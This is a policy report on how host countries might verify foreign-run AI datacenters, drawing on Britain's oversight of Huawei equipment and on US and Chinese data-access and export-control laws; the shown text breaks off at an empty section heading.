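# Verifying foreign-operated AI datacenters: lessons from the oversight of foreign telecom equipment

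## Foreign-built telecom networks and foreign-run AI datacenters

An AI datacenter is a site full of specialised computers on which companies build and run artificial-intelligence systems. Outside the United States, a foreign company often runs the site. The local government has reason to ask what the machines are doing, who can reach the data inside them, and whether the service would continue through a political dispute, but it can learn almost none of this from outside the site. Governments have faced a similar problem with telephone and internet networks that relied on foreign equipment, especially from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Over about two decades, they set up centres to examine the equipment, reviewed its source code, sent it to laboratories, made binding agreements with companies and, in some countries, ordered the equipment removed from the network.

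The host is the state where a network or datacenter is located. A supplier makes the equipment or software, and an operator runs the network or site from day to day. Either may be subject to legal orders from its home government, the government of the country where the company is based. The hosts considered here are middle powers, which are states with significant economic or diplomatic influence that do not lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time).

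### The parts of a telecom network

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (2019) describes the layers of a mobile network. The radio access network consists of the masts and their radio equipment, which connect handsets to the rest of the network. Transport equipment carries traffic from the masts to the core, where software checks who the user is and routes the call. Staff use management and support systems to set up services, send bills and monitor the network's performance. A fixed broadband network has a similar structure, with fibre to the house in place of radio.

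Some of these parts matter far more than others. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rated the central control functions as critical, the radio network as high and transport equipment as moderate, because equipment that sends light down a fibre doesn't need to read the data it carries. In older networks, each core function ran on its own dedicated machine. In 5G, the functions are becoming programs that run on shared, ordinary servers and are managed by another layer of software. This makes a 5G core roughly a small datacenter, and whoever controls the underlying layer can interfere with everything that runs on it.

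Administrators reach all this equipment through the management plane. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) describes it as the most powerful part of the network and the main target for an attacker. It gives the example of the American operator T-Mobile, where an intruder obtained the personal data of nearly 50 million customers in 2021, perhaps because a piece of test equipment left the management plane open to the internet.

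### Updates and remote access

A supplier of network equipment usually stays involved until the equipment is decommissioned, providing fixes, updates, training, replacement parts and upgrades. The supplier wrote the software and employs the people who understand it best, so when the operator's staff can't fix a fault, the supplier's engineers may log in remotely and work on the live network. Some operators also pay an outside company to run parts of the network under a managed service contract.

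Both practices make inspection harder. An update can replace a program after an inspector has approved it. A remote login can let someone abroad copy data or disrupt service at scale, even if the equipment has no hidden flaw. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport, the NCSC rated the risk from suppliers' administrative access as high, but the risk of a backdoor (malicious functions hidden in the equipment) as only moderate, because a hostile state had easier and safer ways in. Huawei's backdoor rating would have been high without the oversight already in place, which included a UK centre dedicated to examining its products.

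The danger exists even when the supplier is honest. From at least 2016, a group that the UK government tied to China's Ministry of State Security broke into several global firms that manage other companies' computer systems. The group then used those firms' trusted connections to reach their customers.

### Why Huawei and ZTE worried governments

In October 2012 the US House intelligence committee warned American companies against buying network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Pennington (2012), in *US panel*, reported for the Associated Press that the committee also wanted regulators to block the two companies' mergers and acquisitions in the United States, and wanted their components kept out of government computer systems. Part of the suspicion came from the companies' origins. Ren Zhengfei, a former Chinese military officer, founded Huawei in 1988, and state-owned enterprises with links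 to China's Ministry of Aerospace founded ZTE in 1985, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 increased the concern. British officials warned in their 2019 review that the Chinese state could use the law to direct Huawei, or to direct a single employee without the company's knowledge. They added in a footnote that most states have similar laws, but that countries differ in the rule of law and in how they oversee such powers. The footnote is awkward for a country that hosts American-run datacenters, because the kind of law that made Huawei suspect is common. The host country has to judge how far it trusts the institutions that govern how such a law is used.

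Spying was only part of the concern. Poor software engineering could make equipment fail without any attack, and Huawei had about 35% of the UK's 4G access market and about 45% of full-fibre access. A third country could also disrupt the supply of equipment. In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies' sales to Huawei and 68 affiliates. Britain then postponed its decision on high-risk suppliers because it could not yet tell how the restrictions would affect the availability and reliability of Huawei's products.

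Excluding a country's products does not keep that country's attackers out. The NCSC found evidence of Russian attacks on UK telecom networks that contained no Russian equipment. The attackers exploited weaknesses in the networks' design.

### The parts of an AI datacenter

An AI datacenter houses accelerator chips, which perform the enormous number of multiplications that AI models require. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, or chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Engineers pack the chips tightly into racks so that they can exchange data quickly, and a fast network connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary datacenter rack. Air cannot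 remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, and large cooling units outside the building release the heat. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site power plants, or both, usually with diesel generators in reserve.

AI datacenters are getting bigger fast. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt site in *The Compute Coalition* and found that chips and servers account for the large majority of the capital cost. Owners replace that equipment every three to six years, so a host's inventory of the hardware goes out of date on the same schedule.

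The hardware runs several layers of software. Firmware, the low-level code inside each chip and server, starts the machine. Above it, other programs divide the machines among customers and assign jobs to each machine. Administrators work through a control plane, which is the counterpart of the telecom management plane and can be in a different country from the machines.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. They can be copied like any other data, and whoever copies them has the model without having paid to train it.

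Training a model means running text or other data through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. The largest models need a great many chips at once for this. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Serving a model means loading a copy of the finished weights and using it to answer requests. A training site puts a valuable new set of weights at risk, while a serving site puts at risk both a copy of the weights and the questions and documents that users send. Many chips can do both, so a host that approved a serving site may end up with a training site after a change of software.

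A datacenter's location is a poor guide to whose requests it is answering. Epoch AI calculates that a signal needs roughly 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo, whereas a model may take ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply. A datacenter in one country can therefore serve customers on another continent without their noticing the distance. The host country can easily establish that the site exists, and roughly how large it is, because its cooling equipment is visible in satellite pictures, but outsiders often do not know for sure who is using its computing power.

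### Who runs the machines

In the telecom disputes, a domestic company usually ran the foreign equipment. Huawei sold base stations to British operators, whose own staff held administrator accounts, kept logs and decided which remote sessions to allow. The operators could test updates before installing them and choose another supplier for later purchases. The government could regulate the operators because they were licensed companies on its own soil. UK telecom companies may outsource work, but under the code of practice they stay responsible for the security of their networks and need enough in-house capacity to meet that duty.

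Many AI datacenters have no such domestic company. One foreign firm chooses the chips, installs the software, holds the administrator accounts and reads the logs. The host country still has its laws, planning system and grid connection, but it may have no engineer of its own with access to the systems. It may also have to deal with three separate foreign businesses: the chipmaker, the operator and the company whose model runs on the site. A foreign company's home government may be involved from the start. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) quotes OpenAI's offer to build AI infrastructure with other countries "in coordination with the US government".

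The operator and the host share some interests. A company that keeps valuable weights at a site wants to keep thieves out and has good reason to look for flaws in the chips it buys. The host can rely on the operator's self-interest for those risks, much as it once relied on its own phone companies. It can't do so when the concern is the operator itself, or an order to the operator from its home government.

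The contrast between the two industries is imperfect because telecom companies now put parts of their networks on cloud services. The cloud provider administers the physical machines and the virtualisation layer, and the telecom company administers only its own software. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology treats such a cloud provider as an outside administrator of the network, and tells telecom companies to understand what would happen if their cloud environment lost contact with its control plane. UK regulations also require a network provider to take appropriate measures so that it could, if necessary, run the network without people, equipment or stored data abroad. A foreign-run AI datacenter resembles this cloud arrangement without the domestic telecom company. If a local firm runs a cluster of foreign chips, however, the older telecom pattern applies with fairly little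 change.

### How often the operator is foreign

The best available count comes from Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They searched 193 countries and found 775 datacenter projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each country, and used Google and industry databases when that gave no clear result. They reviewed every entry by hand and took nothing directly from the AI's summaries. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the datacenter's operations or provided cloud services there. Because chip numbers are public for few projects, they used investment value, which totaled $360 billion, as a proxy for computing capacity.

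| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but those projects are large. Every AI project for which GPU information was available used American-designed GPUs, regardless of who ran it.

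The bottom row shows the obvious weakness in these figures, which is that more than half the projects had no identified operator, perhaps partly because some planned sites have not announced one. The main finding would hold even if every unassigned dollar belonged to a domestic company. American operators would then have 48% of the total value against 47% for domestic operators, and 56% against 44% for AI projects. If the unassigned money instead divides like the rest, the American share is about 75% both overall and for AI projects.

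Other limits are harder to quantify. The search question used the term "sovereign compute projects", which probably favoured sites with government backing over purely commercial ones. Many projects reported no investment value, and public information on China is thin. The total includes both planned and working sites, and 12% of projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. Richardson and colleagues put foreign operation at about 53% of value, but this seems to count Chinese firms inside China as foreign. The appendix to the preprint, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), attributes only 1% to Chinese firms outside China, which would bring the total nearer to 49%. The study also misses two years of very rapid building since its cut-off.

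The study also measures something narrower than control, because a company's nationality gives its home government only a legal basis for claiming authority over what the company does abroad. Whether the government can use that authority to obtain data or have machines switched off depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments. For some middle powers, the question still concerns planned sites. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI chip cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

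### Methods governments have used

Telecom regulators and security agencies have relied on five main methods, often several at once. Britain examined Huawei's products for years and then ordered the company's equipment out of its 5G networks. The removal is due to finish in 2027, according to thinkbroadband's *Government accepts recommendations of diversification report on telecoms supply chain*.

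| Method | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation centre | Cleared staff at a permanent facility examine a supplier's products for the government | Skilled staff and the supplier's long-term cooperation |
| Code review | Experts read the source code, the program as people write it | Proof that the software in use came from that code |
| Laboratory certification | A laboratory tests a product against a published standard and issues a certificate | A standard that covers the real risks, and new tests after updates |
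| Mitigation agreement | A company accepts binding security duties in return for permission to operate | A government able to detect and punish a breach |
| Restriction or removal | The government limits where a supplier's equipment may go, or orders it out | Legal powers, another supplier, time and money |

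## Deciding what a host country needs to verify

Worries about a foreign-run datacenter usually begin as statements like "our data may not be safe there", which are too vague for an inspector to test. An inspector can test a narrower claim, such as "from January to June, nobody employed by the operator could open the health ministry's stored files without a key that the ministry held". This claim specifies the people, the action, the files and the period, so evidence could show it to be false. The host can also use it to work out what access to request, and therefore which oversight method is worth paying for.

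The claim "the operator cannot read our data" is about how the system is built, so a host country can have a tester try to break it. The claim "the operator does not read our data" is harder to test because it is about behaviour, and the best evidence is a log that the operator usually keeps. The host should ask for the first promise wherever the engineering allows, even though it is harder for the operator to make. If the host settles for the second, it should recognise that it is relying on the operator's word.

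### Five claims to test

A host can show fairly easily that the operator cannot read stored data. The host encrypts the files, keeps the key and has testers confirm that the operator's staff see only scrambled text. This is harder to show when the operator is serving a model, because the chips normally work on the readable text of a request. That text sits in memory for a while, and an administrator with enough privileges could copy it. Some chips can shield the memory from the operator, but then the host has to trust the chipmaker. Otherwise the host needs a live copy of the administrators' session records, sent to a system that the operator can't alter. Records with no sign of copying would support the claim, but they wouldn't rule out access by a route that nobody thought to record.

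The host can partly check from outside whether the operator is able to cut or degrade the service without notice. It can send a fixed set of test questions every day and record the speed and quality of the answers, which would probably expose a slower service or a weaker model than promised. To learn whether the site depends on people abroad, the host can ask for a drill in which engineers disconnect the site from its foreign control plane and watch what keeps working. Both tests show only how the system worked that day. The operator or its government could still decide to restrict the service later, and companies have suspended foreign customers before.

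The claim that the machines run only declared work has had the most technical attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits it into two checks, one that declared jobs are what the operator says they are and one that there are no other jobs. The second check compares the computing time declared with the time available. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which can supply 2.4 million chip-hours in a day. If the declared jobs add up to 2.3 million, the remaining 100,000 chip-hours, equal to about 4,200 chips running all day, are either idle time or undeclared work. Power meters can help to tell the two apart, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. But if the total is uncertain by just 1%, 1,000 chips, or about 14 standard Nvidia racks, could be running undeclared work without this comparison revealing it.

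That margin matters more to a host than to the arms-control negotiators Baker and colleagues had in mind, who would be looking for violations that use thousands of chips for months. An intelligence agency that wanted a model to sift intercepted messages might need far fewer chips. Baker and colleagues also expect that people could get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until there is substantial further research.

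The operator's own records would fill some of the gap. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged that a company renting out computing power could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer was training a frontier model, and how much computing the job used. To learn what kind of data the customer trained on, the company would need access to the customer's code and data. The paper proposes that these companies monitor their customers on a government's behalf. A host that doubts the operator can't simply adopt this scheme, because the records would come from the company under examination. The host also needs to know who the customers are, because metering can't detect military use. A request to summarise a document looks much the same from an army as from an insurer.

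Every test described so far depends on the hardware and software being what the operator says they are. To check that, the host can compare serial numbers with an inventory, send random units to a laboratory, review code and collect signed reports from the chips about the software they have loaded. All of these checks could miss a hidden function in the chip's design. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an unsolved research problem. The chipmaker and the operator may also share a home government, in which case the host can't treat either one's claims as independent confirmation of the other's.

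The last claim, that outsiders cannot steal from the site or sabotage it, is too strong, because no site can keep out everyone. The host has to decide which kind of attacker the site must withstand, perhaps a criminal gang or a well-funded intelligence service, and hire people to imitate one. They should test the building as well as the computers. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes how attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperatures, forcing stores to throw away stock. An AI datacenter that lost its cooling would have to stop work. Operators are likely to cooperate with this kind of test. It may still miss an intruder who is already inside and keeping quiet, and US agencies warn that state-backed groups wait inside critical networks in this way.

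| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Access the host needs | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does not read the host's data | Keys held by the host; tests of what administrators can open; session records | System settings and a live copy of the logs | Copying by a route that the logs miss |
| The operator cannot cut or degrade service without notice | Daily test questions; a drill without the foreign control plane | An ordinary user account; the operator's help with the drill | Later decisions by the operator or its home government |
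| The machines run only declared work | Job records and customer identities, compared with power and network measurements | The operator's records; sensors inside the site | Jobs smaller than the margin of error; the purpose of a job |
| The hardware and software are what the operator says they are | Inventory; laboratory samples; code review; signed reports from chips | Entry to the machine halls; spare units; source code and updates | Hidden functions in a chip's design; changes after the check |
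| Outsiders cannot steal from or sabotage the site | Mock attacks by a specified kind of attacker; staff vetting; tests of cooling and power controls | Permission to attack; incident records | Undetected intruders; stronger attackers |

### Flaws, backdoors and legal orders

Arguments about Huawei often failed to distinguish three causes of harm. A programmer may make a mistake that leaves a product open to attack. Someone may plant a backdoor on purpose. A home government may use a published law to order the company to hand over data or stop a service, even if it keeps the order itself secret. The damage may look the same to the host country, but inspection helps much more against some of these causes than others.

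Reviewing a supplier's product is most effective against mistakes. Nobody is hiding them, so a reviewer with enough time and good tools will keep finding them, and an honest supplier has reason to fix them. Each fix makes the product somewhat safer, though the review can never show that no mistakes remain.

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses where to put it and knows that inspectors will look. One deliberate weakness is enough, and they can make it look like a programming error, so even a reviewer who finds it may be unable to prove intent. They can also put it in the chip rather than in the code under review, or send it to one customer in a later update. Inspection still sometimes helps by making a backdoor harder to plant and more likely to be discovered. British officials credited their oversight of Huawei with lowering the risk of backdoors.

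A foreign legal order may leave nothing for an inspector to find, because an administrator can carry it out through an ordinary login. But an inspector can establish what the operator could hand over or switch off if ordered to. The operator can hand over only encrypted files if the host holds the sole key to its stored data, and an order to disconnect does less damage if local staff can run the site alone. An inspector can't establish whether an order will come. When Australia's government shut high-risk suppliers out of 5G, it argued that no technical control could make up for a supplier's exposure to orders from abroad.

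The causes can also combine. A government could order a company to plant a backdoor, or it could tell its own hackers about a mistake the company has not yet fixed. To assess the legal part of the problem, a host has to read the home government's laws, which vary a good deal between countries in what they cover and who oversees their use.

### American orders for data

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of March 2018 grew out of a drugs case. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, but Microsoft refused to hand over the contents because it had stored them in Dublin. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* recounts that an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, but Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule. A service provider under US jurisdiction must now produce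 customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps the data. The Act does not define that phrase, according to *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019).

This power is for criminal investigations, and it has limits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that for a warrant, an independent judge must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. Investigators may not collect data in bulk. The Act also gives them no new power to make a company decrypt data, so who holds the encryption keys matters a great deal. The department wrote the paper to defend the law, and by emphasizing warrants it leaves out some of the statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the statute's text, investigators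 can use a subpoena or a lesser court order to get some material that a company holds only for storage or processing, provided they notify the customer.

Using a foreign subsidiary does not guarantee protection, because the court considers who controls the data. The statute covers companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public. That probably includes a datacenter that rents out chips or processes users' requests, but probably not one that only trains its owner's models. The U.S. Department of Justice names 16 other countries that claim such powers, including Brazil, Canada and France.

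In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent (PPC Land, *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*). *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) says this testimony removed any remaining doubt about the danger to Canada, where foreign infrastructure supports more than 80% of cloud services. The testimony shows what the law permits, but not how often the US government obtains such data.

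The host may not find out about an order. A company can normally tell the customer, but a judge can forbid this, generally for up to a year under the department's policy. Even without such a ban, the notice goes to the account holder, who may not be the host government.

A host can gain some protection from American data orders by signing a CLOUD Act agreement with the US. If an order would then break the host's law, the company may ask an American court to cancel or change it, as long as the target is neither American nor living in the US. Without an agreement, the company has to rely on comity, the older and vaguer principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. So far only Britain and Australia have agreements, and Daskal (2026) reports in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that talks with the EU and Canada have stalled. In return for an agreement, the host has to remove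 its own legal barriers to qualifying American orders, though it may try to negotiate a term that stops the US from using the agreement to target its residents.

### American foreign-intelligence collection

A host has more to fear from intelligence law, which gives foreigners weaker safeguards. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a warrant or a judge's review for each target, and compel American communication companies to help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a special court reviewed the rules for choosing targets and handling the results, and could approve the programme for up to a year at a time. A company could challenge a demand in that court, but one that ignored a valid demand faced fines of at least $250,000 a day, according to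 the Brennan Center, an American legal institute.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the court had reportedly renewed its approval in March and existing orders stay in force until they expire. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the final date as 17 March 2027 and reports that senior Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Opponents want a warrant requirement first. That reform would probably do little for a host country, because the warrant would cover searches for Americans' information.

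If nothing replaces Section 702, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would add substantial protection for foreign companies and ordinary users, but less for the host's own ministries, because a foreign government is a foreign power. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as covering surveillance conducted inside the US, so it matters most when a site's data or logs pass through the operator's American systems.

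### Export controls

Export controls come closer than either of these laws to being a tool for switching off a datacenter, because they govern the supply of chips, software and technical help. By mid-2025 the US was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to Baker and colleagues. A new restriction doesn't stop installed chips from working, but it can block updates, spare parts and the new chips a site needs every few years.

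The checks on this power are weak from the host's point of view. The US Commerce Department can tighten its rules or add a company to its restricted list without first proving a crime in court. It listed Huawei this way in 2019. The controls can also still apply after a chip is delivered, since sending it on to a third country may require another licence. A host can read the licence conditions and keep spare parts, which would at least give it more time to respond.

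### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Their staff may enter restricted premises, question people and examine files. They may also take over communications equipment and buildings, but must later return them and pay compensation. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, criminal prosecution. The agencies may work in China or abroad, but it is unclear from the text how far the duty to help binds a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

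China's National Intelligence Law requires agencies to respect human rights and stay within their powers, provides for punishing officials who abuse those powers, and allows people to report them without retaliation. But Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, found these protections hard to use. The law never defines intelligence work, gives no explicit right to refuse a demand, and has no procedure for suspending an improper one during review. A company's complaint might go only to the agency that made the demand.

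Tanner contrasts China with the US, where companies have sued over intelligence demands. The contrast is fair for companies but less reassuring for the host, because the American rules he praises for their detail deal largely with information about Americans, and a company that can go to court may choose not to. The main practical difference is scope. Each American power described here has a stated purpose and covers certain kinds of company or goods, so a host can work out which of its five claims the power threatens, whereas a Chinese demand for "assistance" could threaten any of them. The Chinese law may not be the main source of pressure, since the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes it as partly codifying existing practice.

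### What the home government wants to verify

The home government has its own worries, including about what the host might do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes these worries for the United States. Spies or insiders might steal model weights or chips, which might help China catch up. The host might use its own laws to make the company disclose data or change how the site runs. If many important datacenters were abroad, the countries hosting them could use them as leverage in a dispute. These worries are similar to the host's own fears of surveillance and shutdown, with the roles reversed.

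The two governments therefore want to know different things about the same machine. The home government wants to know that each chip is still in the datacenter, since someone could smuggle out a standalone chip such as Nvidia's H100. The host mainly wants to know what the chip is doing. Regularly counting the chips and checking their serial numbers would address much of the home government's concern but almost none of the host's.

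The interests of the host and home governments diverge most over undeclared military work. The home government may have ordered the work, and would then have a strong reason to hide it from the host, even though it could lead to an attack on the host's territory. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon datacenter facilities in the Middle East. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not that was true, a host in Bahrain's position would want to know what the site was doing before an enemy attacked it on suspicion of military work.

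Both governments want to keep thieves and saboteurs out, so the claim about outsiders is the natural place to begin cooperating. Even there, the home government would see the host's inspectors as possible spies, because an inspector with enough access to check the site's defences would learn where they are weak, and one who could read the running code might be able to copy the weights.

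## Choosing who examines the technology

An operator worried about spies will not open its code and machine halls to everyone, so how much a host country sees depends partly on who does the examining. Britain had Huawei pay for a permanent centre staffed by people with British security clearance. Other governments rely on laboratories that test equipment against a published standard. Some suppliers, including Huawei, Kaspersky and Microsoft, have invited governments to read code in rooms the suppliers control.

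### The evaluation centre in Banbury

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and later sold equipment to most of the other large operators. In 2010 it agreed with the government on ways to manage the risk. One of the most important was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Silicon UK dates the opening ceremony to 24 November 2010.

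The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* describes an unusual division of authority. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs, but the centre's primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, later took over this role. This arrangement let Huawei keep its source code inside the company and gave the government examiners it had vetted itself.

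The staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the highest clearance that Britain routinely grants and the one its intelligence services require. Vetting typically took six months, during which recruits worked under escort, and some resigned when they saw the questionnaire.

The centre did two main kinds of work. In a product evaluation, staff tested one piece of equipment, usually without considering where a phone company would install it. In a solution evaluation, they examined several products together as part of a particular phone company's network. The NCSC, the phone companies and the centre discussed priorities each year, and a technical director at the NCSC approved the final programme, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

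GCHQ and Huawei had to agree on who would head the centre. When the first head, a GCHQ veteran of 40 years, was about to retire, Huawei drafted the job description and GCHQ approved it. A senior GCHQ official chaired the interviews, and Huawei's global cyber security officer sat on the panel. The panel chose David Pollington from Microsoft, who travelled to Shenzhen in January 2015 so that Huawei could ratify his appointment. The British government thought the process had taken too long.

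### The Oversight Board and the auditors

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this arrangement for effectively leaving Huawei to police itself, and asked for an urgent review of the centre and a stronger role for GCHQ. The Taipei Times (2016) describes the criticism as heavy.

The prime minister's National Security Adviser carried out the review that December. The adviser found Huawei's cooperation exemplary once the systems were in place, and concluded that the centre was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. The adviser recommended closer supervision but left Huawei in charge of the centre.

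The government set up an Oversight Board in early 2014 to provide that supervision. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive, Ryan Ding, was deputy chair. Government departments, BT, Vodafone, Huawei's UK management and the head of the centre also had seats. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. Each year the Board advised the National Security Adviser on whether the centre was independent and competent, and published its advice.

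The Board also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing, the planning and reporting of evaluations, and Huawei's cooperation. Their second audit was detailed enough to include an advisory note about the centre's cleaners. The first found a more serious weakness. Huawei's UK managers calculated the annual bonuses of the people examining Huawei's products, and told the centre's management only after issuing the bonuses. The Board rated the risk as low, and the centre's managers agreed to review future bonuses.

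Later audits found weaknesses in Huawei's cooperation. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that six of the centre's nine requests for hardware in 2020 arrived late, and that auditors had reported similar delays in previous years. The Board judged that the delays did not harm the centre's work. Huawei's letter giving the centre's head authority over money and hiring also expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it.

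Ernst & Young's audits did not assess the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ and later the NCSC reviewed themselves. The auditors also did not check who could enter the building or its computer systems, and they gave no opinion on whether the overall arrangement was appropriate. A good audit result therefore meant that the agreed procedures were working, but it could not address Parliament's objection to the procedures themselves.

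### How much the centre could examine

| Year | Staff | Product evaluations | Whole-network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 |

At the end of 2019 the centre had 39 staff. Its budget covered 40, plus two extra posts for flexibility. That year it met the NCSC's target of evaluating every relevant product at least once every two years. At a rate of 42 products a year, it could cover about 84 products on that schedule, all from one supplier. It also wrote eight reports that year on subjects such as whether Huawei had fixed earlier problems.

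In 2020 the centre produced 30 reports: 24 on products, five on whole networks and one on software quality. Output fell mainly because of the pandemic, since staff could do the core work only inside the secure building.

Whole-network evaluations hardly increased over this period, although the staff grew by more than half. Product evaluations were easier to speed up because many covered updates to equipment the centre had already examined, and staff used automated tools for the basic testing. A host should therefore be careful about judging a centre by its total output, because most of it may be the simpler work.

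Finding staff was probably harder than finding money. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2016) reported that between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications, interviewed 29 people in person and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew before starting. The centre gained about one employee for every 45 applications, even though Britain has a large intelligence service and cybersecurity industry to recruit from.

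### Huawei's influence over the centre

Paying for the centre does not seem to have bought Huawei favourable results. In 2015 and 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offered only "limited assurance", because the centre's work had exposed problems in Huawei's engineering. Two years later the Board wrote that it had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's ability to complete its planned improvements. All the Board's members, including those from Huawei, approved that report.

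The favourable early verdicts are harder to interpret. By 2020 the NCSC had evidence of significant problems with Huawei's products over several years, so the HCSEC Oversight Board may have been too generous in 2015 and 2016. Huawei's influence could explain this, but so could the centre's limited experience and smaller staff. The Board reported that the centre was finding subtler and more serious flaws in 2015 than the year before, which suggests it had missed some earlier.

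The government found it harder to keep control of what the centre examined. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board warned that "a contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products. It attributed the problem to uncertainty about a telecom security bill then before Parliament, but did not explain what the contract was or who had relied on it. The Board insisted that the NCSC must be able to choose products "in its sole discretion", a right the NCSC already had on paper.

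Huawei's ownership also exposed the centre to American sanctions. The sales restrictions of May 2019 covered the centre because it was part of Huawei's UK business, and the centre's productivity suffered. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, because they saw this as the only way to keep it running. Huawei remained the indirect parent. The Companies House register entry, *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, lists Sir Andrew Cahn as a director from the day of the transfer until October 2023. He had earlier joined Huawei's UK board as a non-executive director.

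### Whether the centre still operates

HCSEC probably still evaluates equipment, but the public evidence is weak. The UK government's October 2022 *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* ordered companies to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by the end of 2027, and made HCSEC the default examiner of the Huawei equipment they could still use. From April 2023, companies could not use this equipment or install ordinary updates without an evaluation. They could install emergency fixes before an evaluation, but needed the government's agreement to keep using them.

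The UK government's *Draft Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* would have required companies to send equipment and updates specifically to HCSEC. The final version lets ministers choose another arrangement if HCSEC can no longer do the job, and they expected that phone companies would then have to evaluate the equipment and updates themselves. Some evaluation will be necessary after 2027, because the direction allows companies to keep some Huawei equipment in fixed fibre networks.

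CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a commercial summary of company records, lists the centre's company as active in Banbury, with accounts to the end of 2024 and a routine filing in December 2025. These filings show that the company exists, but not that anyone there is testing equipment. The Oversight Board does not appear to have published a report since June 2021, so the public has had no comparable account of the centre's staffing, output or findings since then.

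### Accredited laboratories

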